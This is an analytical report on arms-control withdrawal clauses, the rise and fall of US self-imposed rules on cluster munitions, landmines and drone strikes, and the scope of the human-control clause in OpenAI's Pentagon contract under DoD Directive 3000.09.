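A related rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter as written and prohibits any use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using them this way in Ukraine, and that November the OPCW confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Because the convention makes an exception for police use, a government can lawfully keep the chemical, so an army that decides to use it in battle does not have to produce it first.

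### Military necessity and who may declare it

The 1954 Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property bars armies from attacking monuments, museums and similar sites or using them in ways that expose them to damage, but lets them waive this duty where "military necessity imperatively requires" it. The United States and Britain insisted on the waiver over objections from countries that thought it would make the rule meaningless. The waiver did poorly as a way to get reluctant governments to join, since the United States ratified the convention only in 2009 and Britain only in 2017.

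The 1954 convention did not define necessity for ordinary sites or name who could invoke it, which left the decision to whichever soldier was on the spot. General Dwight Eisenhower had warned in a December 1943 order to his forces in Italy that people sometimes spoke of military necessity when they meant military convenience, or even personal convenience. The convention was stricter for a small class of specially protected sites, where the necessity had to be "unavoidable" and only the commander of a force at least the size of a division could establish it.

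The Second Protocol of 1999 extended this approach to all protected sites:

- An army may attack a site only if its function has turned it into a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage.
- An army may use a site for military purposes only if it has no other feasible way to obtain a similar advantage.
- The commander of a battalion or larger force must take the decision, unless circumstances do not permit it.
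- The attacker must give an effective warning when circumstances allow.

Attackers normally need an order from the highest operational level of command to attack a site on the Protocol's new list of the most important sites. The Protocol kept the waiver but took it away from the junior officer under fire, who has the most to gain from it and the least time to think. This requirement also gave investigators a particular person to question afterwards.

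The effect of the Protocol's stricter test is hard to judge. The United States and Russia, whose armies are among those that have fought most since 1999, have not joined the Protocol, so the test does not apply to them. An often-cited case of restraint predates it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq parked two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur. American commanders could lawfully have bombed them but chose not to, because the jets had no runway or servicing equipment nearby and were of little use there. The commanders considered what the attack would gain, as the 1999 text requires every commander to do, although the United States had not yet ratified even the 1954 convention.

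### Leaving with notice

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 supplied the wording for most later withdrawal clauses in arms control. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The party alone makes that judgment, so in practice it only has to give notice, usually three or six months ahead, and under most later treaties it must also state its reasons.

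| Party and treaty | Notice | Took effect | Main reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 March 1993 | Suspended 11 June 1993 | US-South Korean exercises, inspection demands |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 January 2003 | Next day, by its own account | American hostility, pressure from inspectors |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Missile threats from other states and terrorists |
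| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | A prohibited Russian missile |
| United States, Open Skies | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights |
| Russia, Open Skies | 18 June 2021 | 18 December 2021 | The American departure |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions convention | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Threat from Russia |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa Convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Threat from Russia |
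| Finland, Ottawa Convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Threat from Russia |
| Poland, Ottawa Convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Threat from Russia |

North Korea's first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the clearest case of a notice period that did some good. North Korea had promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but when international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, it announced that it would leave. The treaty requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. American diplomats used the time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and the freeze lasted until December 2002.

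North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many governments doubted that a state could resume a notice period after ten years, and the treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea left lawfully. The dispute made no practical difference. North Korea's government had already made its decision before it gave the second notice, the Security Council imposed no sanctions in 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

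#### The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defenses. Either could leave on six months' notice, but neither did for almost thirty years, and there is good evidence that the treaty constrained both. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow, admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading that would have permitted more testing, but Congress used its control of the budget to hold the Pentagon to the older one. In October 2001 the Pentagon was still postponing missile-tracking tests because they might break the treaty.

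Two months later President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two members of Congress sued, arguing that a president could not leave a treaty without their consent, and a court dismissed the case. Construction began on a missile defense site in Alaska two days after the withdrawal took effect. The notice period delayed the work, but nobody used it to negotiate a way to keep the treaty. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never come into force.

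The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, ended differently because one side cheated before either withdrew. Russian officials had complained about the treaty since the mid-2000s, and Russia could have left on six months' notice. The United States concluded that Russia had instead secretly developed a prohibited cruise missile. It made the accusation publicly in 2014 and waited more than four years before giving notice of withdrawal. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

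Russia evidently preferred a breach it could deny to a withdrawal it would have to announce. The notice requirement therefore made leaving less attractive, but it did not make Russia comply. For the United States, the clause mostly set the date when it could leave, although the treaty did delay its testing until then.

The Open Skies Treaty let more than thirty countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Congress had required by law that the administration inform it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration did not comply, and the Justice Department advised that the requirement was unconstitutional. Russia gave its own notice a year later, after the Biden administration had declined to rejoin. The law, which the president could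 disregard, did not slow the US withdrawal, and that withdrawal led to Russia's, as withdrawals from trade concessions had led to further withdrawals.

#### The suspension and expiry of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed on-site inspections. Its withdrawal clause required three months' notice, but the treaty had no provision for suspension. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation anyway, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then stopped sharing most of its own treaty data. Russia had also suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007.

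Russia announced that it would keep to New START's limits on warheads and launchers. This replaced a binding commitment with a unilateral one that inspectors could not check, although American officials did not report any large Russian increase. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry removed the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals without either government having to explain a decision to leave.

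#### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines outright, and campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it as a model. The United States, whose landmine policy has changed several times, never joined. Under the convention's unusual withdrawal clause, a party must give six months' notice and a full explanation, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, has the same rule. Its drafters wanted the ban to hold during war, when an army would most like to escape it.

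In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. It had never held such weapons, so leaving allowed it to acquire them but did not change its existing practice. Twelve days later, the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland followed. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the growing military threat. Lithuania's example may have made it easier to leave the Ottawa Convention, but Russia's war in Ukraine is enough to explain the withdrawals from both treaties.

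Finland destroyed about a million landmines after joining the treaty banning them in 2012, and Poland had already destroyed most of a stockpile of similar size before it ratified that year. When they left, they had no usable stockpile and faced the time and expense of making or buying new mines, so the treaty's effects outlasted their membership. A pledge about software has no such lasting effect, because a government that drops it can change what the software does without rebuilding anything.

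The wartime rule probably also encouraged them to withdraw early, because a government that expects an attack would lose the right to withdraw once it began.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to leave the Ottawa Convention, but because Ukraine was already at war, a withdrawal could not have taken effect until the fighting stopped. In July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, arguing that it had joined in very different security conditions. The text does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected on that ground, but Ukraine did not reverse its decision. The limit on wartime withdrawal therefore did not stop Ukraine from leaving the convention in practice.

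## Weapons rules that governments and companies wrote for themselves and later changed

Lithuania had to give six months' notice before it could leave the cluster munitions convention. The United States never joined that treaty, and in 2017 it used a single memo to drop its own main limit on those weapons. A pledge to keep humans in control only where current policy requires it depends on rules like the American one. Since 2008 the United States has changed its own rules on cluster munitions, landmines and drone strikes, and Google and OpenAI have changed their pledges on weapons. The dates of those changes show roughly how long such rules last.

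### Cluster munitions

Some of the small bombs in a cluster munition fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that barred American forces, after 2018, from using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. Until then a combatant commander, the senior officer for a region, could approve exceptions. Each service would check its own compliance, according to the diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Q&A on New DOD Cluster Munitions Policy*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls the 1% limit "unwaiverable".

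That word barred officials from granting waivers, but they could still replace the policy. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan did so on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the limit was due to apply. The 2008 policy had lasted nine years and five months, but its central limit never took effect. Under Shanahan's memo, commanders may use the older munitions in extreme situations, and the services may keep them, with no deadline, until they have enough better ones. The Pentagon said that giving up its current stocks would have created "a critical capability gap", as Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* reported.

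American conduct had changed before the policy did. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020) records that the United States last used the weapons in Iraq in 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009, and last budgeted for new ones in 2007. The best evidence that the policy itself had an effect is the Army's decision in December 2008 to stop buying a rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bombs failed, but that warhead had last received production money in 2007.

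Shanahan kept part of the old standard. New purchases must either meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that make unexploded bombs less dangerous, which left room to start buying again. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new artillery shell that scatters nine bombs. *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, by Basmaci and Chappell, reports that the public learned of the contract only in February 2026 and that the United States had bought no cluster munitions for almost two decades.

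Congress had written a similar 1% limit on exports into the spending law for 2010, and it has repeated the limit in later years. Shanahan could not remove the statutory limit by memo, but the president can override it in exceptional circumstances. Basmaci and Chappell count at least seven times that President Biden did so to arm Ukraine. He had to make a separate decision each time and faced criticism from both parties. The statute did not prevent exceptions, but it made them more visible and more awkward.

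### Landmines

The Obama administration began to restrict antipersonnel mines in 2014. American forces had used only one such munition, in 2002, since the 1991 Gulf War. Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* reported that in June 2014, after a five-year review, the administration announced it would stop producing and acquiring the mines. In September it renounced their use everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. President Obama put both promises into a directive in 2016.

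The first Trump administration canceled the directive in January 2020. The White House announced this publicly, saying the restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". The Department of Defense had finished a study of its mine policy in 2018, and the Obama rules stayed in place for Trump's first three years in office. The new policy let combatant commanders use mines anywhere, as long as the mines destroyed or deactivated themselves after a time. American forces are not known to have used any under that policy.

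In June 2022 President Biden, who had called the 2020 policy "reckless", again limited the use of antipersonnel mines to Korea, banned nearly all transfers and set the goal of eventually joining the Ottawa Convention. But in November 2024 his administration departed from this policy by agreeing to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it agreed to send more, according to the Stimson Center. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that the administration called the shipments a "limited exception". FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, points out that they ended a 32-year pause in exports. The administration gave a reason for the shipments and was criticized for them, but it did not change the text of the policy.

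On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders in a memo that President Trump had rescinded the Biden policy. The change was not announced, and the memo became public seventeen days later, when The Washington Post obtained a copy. Its interim rules removed the geographic limits and let combatant commanders approve the use of mines and inform Hegseth afterwards (Department of War, 2025). He ordered a full replacement policy within 90 days, by early March 2026.

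By then the United States was at war with Iran. Photographs and press reports from March suggest that American aircraft dropped mines near Iranian villages. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether they had and what the current policy was. The mines in the photographs were antivehicle mines, which the Biden limits did not cover, but the system that drops them also carries antipersonnel mines. If it dropped antipersonnel mines in Iran, which nobody has yet confirmed, the military used them within about three months of the rule's removal, after hardly using them for more than twenty years.

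### Drone strikes outside war zones

In May 2013 President Obama approved rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside war zones. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) allowed a strike only when capture was not feasible and there was near certainty that the target was present and no noncombatant would be hurt. The law of war, by contrast, permits some incidental civilian deaths. The government published a summary at the time and a redacted full text three years later, when a lawsuit might soon have forced its release.

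The president could avoid these rules in two ways. They expressly preserved his authority to approve a lawful strike that did not meet them. They also applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and the government decided which countries were such areas. In 2016 it listed Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*. The Obama administration had begun bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014 under separate rules, so the largest campaign it started after 2013 fell outside the policy.

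President Trump replaced the rules in autumn 2017. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept the near-certainty standard for noncombatants, moved many approvals to lower officials, and reserved the president's "prerogative to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". The administration would not admit that the new rules existed until a federal court ruled against it in 2020, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that sued. President Biden suspended the rules on his first day in office. His officials then found that although the main text kept the near-certainty standard, the rules for particular countries had often made exceptions to it, as Salon (2021) reported, citing The New York Times.

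Biden issued his own rules in October 2022, ten months after his staff had finished them. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required the president to approve each named target, and any departure from the standards needed a separate review and his consent. Trump rescinded the rules and brought back the 2017 version on 30 January 2025, a date given in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The public first heard of a change in February, when unnamed officials described it to CBS News for *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth wrote "Correct" online to confirm the story.

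Congress had tried to make such changes harder to hide. A law summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1549* requires the president to notify several committees within 30 days of changing the rules on the use of force and to publish the unclassified part, but it gives Congress no power to block a change. The Biden administration sent notices in 2021 and 2022, though the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) promised "rigorous standards" without revealing what they were.

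In this series, conduct did change with the text. US Africa Command carried out 10 strikes in Somalia in 2024 and 124 in 2025, according to Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). Long War Journal (2026) counts 48 strikes there during Biden's four years in office and at least 207 from January 2025 to July 2026, and warns that the later figure may be too low because the command now releases less information. The looser rules were probably not the whole cause, since a president who wanted that many strikes could have approved exceptions under Biden's rules, though he would have had to do so repeatedly.

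A government can also expand what such rules allow without editing them, by deciding who counts as a terrorist. Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats that the Trump administration links to drug trafficking groups it has designated as terrorist organizations. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that the campaign had killed at least 221 people by August 2026 and calls the deaths extrajudicial executions. The White House says the attacks are self-defense.

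### Google's and OpenAI's pledges

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons or for other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It kept the right to do other military work. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019, but by the end of 2022 it had won a share of the cloud contract's successor.

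On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that omitted its earlier list of things it would not build. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in the technology. The new principles promised "appropriate human oversight", nearly the same phrase that qualifies the classified agreement Google signed with the Pentagon fourteen months later. Google still showed some restraint after dropping the pledge. The ethics review that preceded its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest took place a year after it deleted the list.

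OpenAI's 2023 usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company removed the second phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said the edit was meant to make the policies clearer. The Intercept drew attention to the missing words two days later. OpenAI then explained that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so the work had begun slightly before the policy changed. By the end of 2024 it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems to shoot down drones. It agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks 25 months after the edit.

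### How long the rules lasted

| Rule | In force | Lasted | Who ended it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, 1% limit | June 2008 to Nov. 2017 | 9 years 5 months | Deputy defense secretary | Press report |
| Landmines, Obama | Sept. 2014 to Jan. 2020 | 5 years 4 months | President | Public statement |
| Landmines, Trump | Jan. 2020 to June 2022 | 2 years 5 months | President | Public statement |
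| Landmines, Biden | June 2022 to Dec. 2025 | 3 years 5 months | President | Press report after 17 days |
| Drone strikes, Obama | May 2013 to autumn 2017 | About 4½ years | President | Press report; text in 2021 |
| Drone strikes, Trump | Autumn 2017 to Jan. 2021 | About 3 years | President | Notice to Congress, press reports |
| Drone strikes, Biden | Oct. 2022 to Jan. 2025 | 2 years 4 months | President | Press report after about a month |
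| Google's weapons pledge | June 2018 to Feb. 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Executives | New text on its website |
| OpenAI's military ban | 2023 or earlier to Jan. 2024 | At least 9 months | Company staff | Press report after two days |

The seven government rules lasted a median of three years and five months. That probably understates how long self-written rules last in general, because the sample covers only subjects on which the rules are known to have changed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, went ten years between its two full versions.

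None of the seven rules ended under the president who adopted it. Presidents made exceptions to their own rules, as Obama did in Iraq and Syria and Biden did for Ukraine, but left replacing them to their successors. Five of the seven ended within the first year of a new president's term. Such rules seem to be at much greater risk from a change of government than from the president who adopted them. The administration that signed the OpenAI agreement in February 2026 had already replaced the landmine and drone-strike rules it inherited.

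Administrations also faced few consequences for replacing a rule. The main one was bad press, which they could reduce by not announcing the change. The European Union condemned the 2020 landmine policy, and humanitarian groups objected to every loosening, but no administration restored a rule because of such criticism. Each tightening came from a new president or a long review.

### What survived the rewriting

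Some limits outlasted every change of government. The United States gave up persistent mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, under President George W. Bush, and every later administration has kept that policy. Hegseth's 2025 memo repeats the ban and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days, which is stricter in some respects than the international protocol that binds the United States. The 1% standard for cluster munitions still applies to purchases, in a weaker form. In each case the military had a substitute. Self-destructing mines can do most of what persistent mines do, whereas nobody had a replacement ready in 2017 for the older cluster munitions.

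A rule requiring a person to approve each strike could last for decades through inertia alone if it slows an army only slightly. If an adversary's drones begin to win because they do not wait for approval, the closer precedent is the policy on older cluster munitions, which was later changed.

Because these rules are easy to rewrite, presidents have been able to tighten them as well as loosen them. Obama and Biden each restricted landmines without joining the Ottawa Convention, which would have required a two-thirds Senate vote that neither was likely to get. Biden suspended Trump's drone-strike rules within hours of taking office, whereas a statute would have taken months to repeal. He took 21 months to write a stricter set. After returning to office, Trump took ten days to undo it because he already had the old text.

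## What current US policy requires, and which weapons the pledge covers

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If any Pentagon policy requires human control of conventional weapons, it should be Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. The directive dates from November 2012 and has outlasted the Pentagon's rules on landmines and drone strikes. The contract cites the version of 25 January 2023, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026.

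### How the directive sorts weapons

The official text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects their targets and requires an extra review by senior officials for some of them. It does not ban or approve any kind of weapon. A program manager could apply it in four steps.

1. *Does the directive cover the system?* It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, and any system that is not a weapon. A surveillance drone without weapons therefore falls outside it, as CNAS (2023) points out in its annotated copy.

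2. *Who selects the targets?* A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That holds even when an operator is watching and can stop it, in which case the weapon is "operator-supervised". A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon that hunts for any tank of that model is autonomous.

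3. *Is the intended use exempt from senior review?* Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (some kinds of jamming, for example) against equipment.

4. *Have senior officials approved it?* Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before the military fields it. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially. In cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary can waive the review.

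Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must also meet some general requirements. Its design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The services must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for more input. Lawyers must review it, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. None of this requires a person to approve each attack.

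Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to a 2023 analysis by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), Gregory Allen took the lack of applicants as strong evidence that the review is demanding. It could also mean that the exemptions already covered everything the services wanted to build.

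### Whether the directive requires human control

The 2023 directive does not use the phrases "human control" or "in the loop". The nearest phrase, "operator control", appears once, in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may track targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the ones already selected and time its shots, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. A weapon that fails this test breaks no rule, but it counts as autonomous and needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

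The 2012 version used the words "human control" at this point in the definition. The 2023 version replaced "human" with "operator" and defined an operator as a person, so the meaning is probably unchanged. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement, described the core of the policy as the same. But the drafters also cut a reference to "loss of control of the system". An official told campaigners that the word "control" had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. American diplomats have objected to the word in international talks for years, because many governments there want a treaty requiring "meaningful human control". OpenAI's clause therefore depends on a term that the Pentagon had removed from the policy the contract cites.

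The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, but broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who decides that the time and place are right can therefore exercise appropriate judgment even if the weapon then finds its own target.

Officials have nevertheless described the policy as stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point. Allen replied in his CSIS piece that neither this directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a rule. Pelini's mistake was odd, since the directive exempts many drone defenses even from senior review. In June 2026 a Pentagon official similarly said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's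 AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive provides for semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which are usually described as having a person in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively.

One provision does in effect require human control, although it does not use those words. Without specific approval, commanders may not use or modify a weapon so that it operates outside the exempt uses. If a drone can select its own targets but is approved only for semi-autonomous use, an operator must select them until senior officials approve the autonomous mode.

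### A flexible standard or an empty one

Human Rights Watch sees a gap in the standard of appropriate human judgment because the directive does not define the appropriate level or specify who decides it. The group also objects that the directive bans no weapon. It wants a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive treats weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at equipment, but allows them after a senior review. It binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

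The 2023 version's definition of "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so one of the criticisms does not hold up. Human Rights Watch feared that the new version had narrowed the definition, so that testers might ignore harm to bystanders when a weapon hit the target its operator intended.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted a document that could adapt to new technology. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may spend weeks on a strike against a bridge, so a fixed rule strict enough for the bridge strike would make the missile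 defense unusable.

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, defends the directive as a trigger for extra scrutiny. Kahn argues that outright bans tend to miss the systems armies commonly use and to leave loopholes for governments that want the rest. Kahn particularly values a rule that requires review of an existing weapon if an upgrade makes it autonomous. Kahn also recounts how the directive has confused readers. Human Rights Watch once called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and some people inside the Pentagon treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to building them.

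The flexible standard is fairly easy to defend as a way to manage weapons programs. Horowitz also trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable where accidents are concerned, because commanders do not want weapons that hit the wrong thing, but reliability does not settle whether a weapon should choose human targets at all. A contract that applies only where policy "requires human control" also depends on a yes-or-no answer, and a standard that varies with the circumstances often doesn't provide one. The directive's drafters had no reason to include one, since they were writing guidance for engineers and reviewers.

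### The wording of the pledge

The terms that OpenAI published do not define their key words, and each of these words affects what the pledge covers.

"Independently" could mean with no person involved, or without a person approving each attack. Under the first meaning, a model could select and attack targets while an operator watched and was able to stop it, even though the directive would count that weapon as autonomous.

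"Direct" certainly covers choosing a weapon's targets, but probably not recommending targets to an officer who then gives the order. The directive applies the word to people, and distinguishes those who authorize the use of a weapon from those who direct its use and those who operate it.

"Autonomous weapons" presumably means what it does in the directive, since the contract cites the directive in its next sentence. If so, the clause does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, whatever the model does in them.

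The phrase "requires human control" causes the most trouble because, taken literally, it makes the clause cover almost nothing. An autonomous weapon is by definition one that, once activated, needs no further intervention by an operator. If policy requires an operator to select the targets, and the military obeys, the weapon operates as a semi-autonomous weapon and the clause does not apply.

A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that the parties must have meant something by the clause, and that "human control" includes the appropriate human judgment the directive requires. Because that requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers, the clause would then prohibit the model from independently directing any autonomous weapon among them, which comes close to OpenAI's unconditional red line. But this reading makes the condition almost redundant, and it equates "control" with "judgment,"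 two words the Pentagon has carefully kept distinct.

A narrower reading gives both the promise and its condition some effect. On this reading, policy requires human control when a weapon may attack only targets that a person has selected, as with the drone approved only for semi-autonomous use. The clause then bars the Pentagon from letting the model select the targets instead. Pentagon policy already forbids that, and both prohibitions end when senior officials approve the weapon as autonomous. This reading seems the most plausible, though nothing in the published terms confirms it.

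The same passage contains two further promises. The Pentagon will not use the model to take over other "high-stakes decisions" that the same law, regulation or policy requires a person to approve. And any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment, as the directive provides. The testing promise is the firmest of the three, because it covers semi-autonomous weapons and does not depend on whether another rule requires a human.

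### Five cases

Suppose the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's model to do the targeting in each of five systems. Under the narrower reading of "requires human control", the clause would apply to them as follows.

| System | Status under the directive | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, supervised, exempt from senior review | No |
| Loitering munition | Semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target; autonomous, and needs senior review, if it finds its own | Only if it finds its own target, and then until officials approve it |
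| Swarm sent against a specific target group | Semi-autonomous while the group stays together | No, but unclear once the group scatters |
| Software that assigns targets to many drones | Disputed | Only if the software is part of an autonomous weapon, and then until officials approve it |
| Language model that ranks targets for a person to approve | Outside the directive | No |

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles at close range, can detect, track and fire by itself. It does not need a senior review because it protects a crewed ship, attacks equipment, and has an operator who can stop it. Policy requires someone who can intervene but does not require that person to choose the targets. The clause would therefore not prevent a model from doing the gun's targeting under the same supervision, although a language model in a distant data center would be much too slow.

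A loitering munition circles over an area until there is something to attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, compare the signals it detects with a library of enemy radars, and attack a match without human approval. An American equivalent would need senior review because it searches for targets instead of defending a base or a ship. The clause would forbid the Pentagon to have the model pick the weapon's targets until officials approved the weapon, and would permit it after that.

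Some loitering munitions can operate either semi-autonomously or autonomously. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate with one another, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Only design choices and procedure keep such a drone semi-autonomous. The clearest example of what the clause forbids would be a commander switching to autonomous attacks without approval and using OpenAI's model to choose the targets. The Pentagon would then be breaking its contract as well as its directive.

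The swarm is harder to classify. In an example from the same Just Security article, a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. An operator has selected a specific target group, so the weapons are semi-autonomous and the clause does not apply, even if the model divides the tanks among the drones. But the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones attack any tank they find nearby, they are attacking a general class of target and have become autonomous. If they can pick out the original tanks, the Pentagon could argue that the operator's selection still applies.

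The directive gives the Pentagon some support for that argument. It classes a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds only the selected targets, so it allows some risk of error. The Pentagon interprets its own directive, so in a doubtful case it would also decide the scope of its promise to OpenAI, much as a state does under a self-judging exception.

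The definitions matter most for software that assigns targets to many drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, June 2026) argues that people still read the Pentagon's definition as if it concerned the drone or missile. In Ukraine, systems such as Delta combine sensor feeds and coordinate large numbers of drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software to select targets without an operator soon, and they want the definition to cover it explicitly.

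The directive's existing text may already require senior review of drones that attack targets chosen by software. Such a drone is not semi-autonomous, because no operator, meaning a person, has selected the targets. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined one broadly as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs. The drones and the software could therefore form a single autonomous weapon that needs senior review. The opposing argument is that the software is a separate system that falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon, and that each drone only flies to the location it receives. The clause would then have no autonomous weapon to apply to.

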